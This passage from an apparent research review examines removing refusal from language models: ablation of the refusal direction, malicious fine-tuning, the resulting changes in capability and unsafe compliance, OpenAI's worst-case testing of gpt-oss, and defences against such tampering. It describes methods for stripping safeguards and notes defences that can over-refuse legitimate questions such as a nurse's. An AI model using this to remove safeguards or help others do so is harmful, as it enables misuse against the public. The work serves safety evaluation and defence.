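| 7 billion parameters, short | 4.7% | 0.0% | 94.0% | 89.3% |
| 14 billion parameters, longer | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
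| 14 billion parameters, short | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.7% |

Before the edit, the largest model looked incapable of the task because it refused every time. Afterwards it succeeded on most programs. The smallest model had seldom refused even before the edit, and afterwards it still failed at least half the time, often by copying the program unchanged or altering the wrong part. In this experiment, removing refusal revealed an ability that the larger models already had, but did not create one in the smallest.

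On the longer programs, the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded in about 81% of its attempts before the edit and 90% after, so it handled the newly accepted requests about as well as the others. On the short programs, it succeeded in 141 of 143 attempts before and 134 of 150 after. Even if it failed on all seven newly accepted requests, it must also have failed on some that it had handled before. The drop suggests a small loss of skill, although random variation between attempts could explain part of it.

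No such comparison is possible for the 14-billion-parameter model. The edited model was competent, with a success rate of 88–97%, but the original might have done better. Carleo and colleagues also rejected edited models that failed a check for refusal, perplexity and coherent code, so their results cover only edits that had already passed a basic test for damage.

### More unsafe compliance, little change in skill

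Young (2026) argues that compliance is not the same as competence, citing a result from *Ablating Safety* (David and Gervais, 2026). David and Gervais removed a refusal direction from the activations of three small Qwen2.5 models while the models ran, leaving the weights unchanged. Unsafe compliance rose from 0.10 to 0.47, while the score on security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

The security score averages results on 30 defensive tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code. Unsafe compliance is the share of ten separate misuse requests that a model answered with procedural language instead of refusing, whether or not the answer was correct. Across the three models, unsafe compliance rose from 0.10 to 0.47, or from 3 of 30 responses to 14. Neither measure shows whether the models were any good at the tasks they had newly agreed to do.

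Reducing refusals also could not have raised the security score much. The original models refused 17% of the security tasks, and removing the refusal direction lowered this to 11%. If refused tasks scored zero and the models did all the newly attempted ones perfectly, the average would have risen by only about 0.06. Removing a random direction lowered refusals by the same amount and gave a score of 0.47, so perhaps 0.03 of the increase came from the refusal direction. With 30 tasks, that is too little to distinguish from noise.

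The average also hides differences between the models. The 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.39 to 0.54, while the averages imply that the smallest model's score fell by roughly 0.1. In a pilot with 26 prompts, the same intervention lowered the scores of all three models.

Fine-tuning on security tasks raised the average score to 0.87, with unsafe compliance at 0.13. The original models refused in at most 17% of their responses, so most of this gain must have come from learning the tasks or the expected form of the answers. An evaluator who saw only the fine-tuned models might wrongly conclude that the original models already had all of this skill but refused to use it.

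### Does lost capability limit misuse?

If removing refusal makes a model worse, the damage might protect the public, because a model that complies but performs badly is of little help to someone with harmful aims. This argument requires four things to be true:

- Removing refusal lowers the model's capability.
- The loss affects the tasks that misuse requires.
- The damaged model is no longer useful for those tasks.
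- People who want to misuse the model can't get a version without the damage.

Most edits that remove refusal lower a model's scores on general benchmarks only slightly, but a few lower them a lot. Young notes that these large losses qualify an earlier report by Dombrowski and colleagues that removing refusal preserves response quality.

How much the loss of capability matters depends on the task. Carleo and colleagues found high success rates on one security task, so general losses wouldn't have offered much protection there. Some edits make the model produce more false statements, which could be a greater obstacle to a user who relies on it for facts.

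A damaged model can remain useful, especially if the user can check its work. Code, for example, is often easy to check by running it. Suppose an edit lowers the success rate on a task from 90% to 60%. If attempts are independent and the user can recognise a correct result, three attempts give at least one success 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). A user who can't check the answers benefits much less from repeated attempts and may act on a wrong answer.

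The argument's main weakness is that undamaged versions may be available. Some published edits remove nearly all refusal with little measured loss of capability, and fine-tuning can preserve or improve it. Only one person has to make a good version and share it, so a developer can't count on lost capability as a safeguard, though it may hinder a user who has a badly edited model.

### Does a damaged model understate the risk?

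A safety evaluator may remove refusal to find out whether a model could perform a dangerous task. If the edit also makes the model less capable, a low score could make the original model look safer than it is.

Suppose an evaluator would be concerned if a model solved more than 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. The edited model solves 45%. On harmless tasks of the same kind and difficulty, the original solves 80% and the edited model 70%. If the edit reduced success on the dangerous tasks by the same proportion, the original could solve about 51% of them. If it reduced success by the same number of percentage points, the original could solve 55%. Both estimates are above 50%, so the evaluator would be wrong to clear the original model based on the edited model's score.

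This argument holds only if the edit lowered performance on the dangerous tasks themselves. A loss on a general benchmark is indirect evidence of that, and the edit might affect even closely matched harmless tasks differently from the dangerous ones.

Fine-tuning can instead overstate what the original model could do, because it can add skill. But fine-tuning is the more relevant test of what other people could turn the model into.

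Both arguments can start from the same measured loss in capability. If a better edit avoids that loss, the public gets little protection from it, but an evaluator who tested only the worse edit will still underestimate what the model can do.

### Estimating the upper limit

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tried to estimate the worst case by making the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, which they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and gave it a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges in an environment where it could write and run code.

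The fine-tuned gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model may have slightly increased the biological capabilities available from open-weight models. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

According to the model card, OpenAI used the tests to judge whether hostile fine-tuning could bring gpt-oss-120b to the High level and whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored the same or nearly the same.

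These tests estimate the upper limit better than a single edit does, but they don't prove that nobody could exceed that estimate. Another team might have better training data, more computing power or a technique that didn't exist in 2025. The comparison with other models also reflects only the time of testing, while the released weights remain available as techniques improve.

More recent advice is to test several strong attacks. Young cites two studies of model tampering and writes that tampering tests need strong, well-tuned attacks to approach worst-case behaviour. He proposes that audits of refusal removal include a direction-based edit and a higher-rank optimised edit, with at least two runs of each. Auditors would also use prompts from several sources, more than one judge and several limits on divergence, and would check capability. He notes that this would omit fine-tuning attacks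 and reasoning modes, so it would complement OpenAI's approach rather than replace it.

### Defences and what they may cost

A developer can also train a model so that refusal is harder to remove. Yu and colleagues used adversarial training, in which a model practises refusing harmful requests while the feature that normally drives refusal is disabled. Extended-refusal training, by Abu Shairah and colleagues, spreads the signal for refusal across many tokens. Muhamed and colleagues add decoy directions, which mislead an attacker who tries to estimate the real one. Young summarises the results:

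| Defence | Measure | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Success rate of the attack on Llama-3-8B | 53% | 10% |
| Extended-refusal training | Drop in refusal after abliteration | 70–80% | At most 10% |
| Decoy directions | Success rate of the attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88.7% | 18% |

The rows come from different experiments, so they don't show which defence is best. Attackers have overcome defences of this general kind in some tests.

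These figures measure refusal and attack success, but not how each defence affects ordinary capability. Nikolić and colleagues taught models to refuse an extra subject without a noticeable loss elsewhere, but they cite a study by Mai and colleagues in which some defences against jailbreaks reduced performance. A developer should therefore compare the model with and without the defence on the same benchmarks. The comparison should also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because a defence that doesn't lower the MMLU score could still make the model refuse more of a nurse's questions about overdoses.

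Russinovich instead assumes that someone will remove the refusal, and makes the model answer most hazardous requests with false information. Such answers could score well on StrongREJECT if they were specific and convincing, so an evaluator would have to check whether they were correct. The defence could also harm legitimate users of an edited model. If the model treated the nurse's question as hazardous, its answer might contain a false dose, which is more dangerous than a refusal.

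*INSEP* (2026) proposes defending against abliteration by deliberately making the refusal direction inseparable from the rest of the model. If every edit that removed refusal also destroyed useful abilities, the lost capability would limit misuse. But the developer would have to show that the loss occurs under many different edits and that fine-tuning can't easily repair it. Such a model could also be harder to correct if it refused too many harmless requests.
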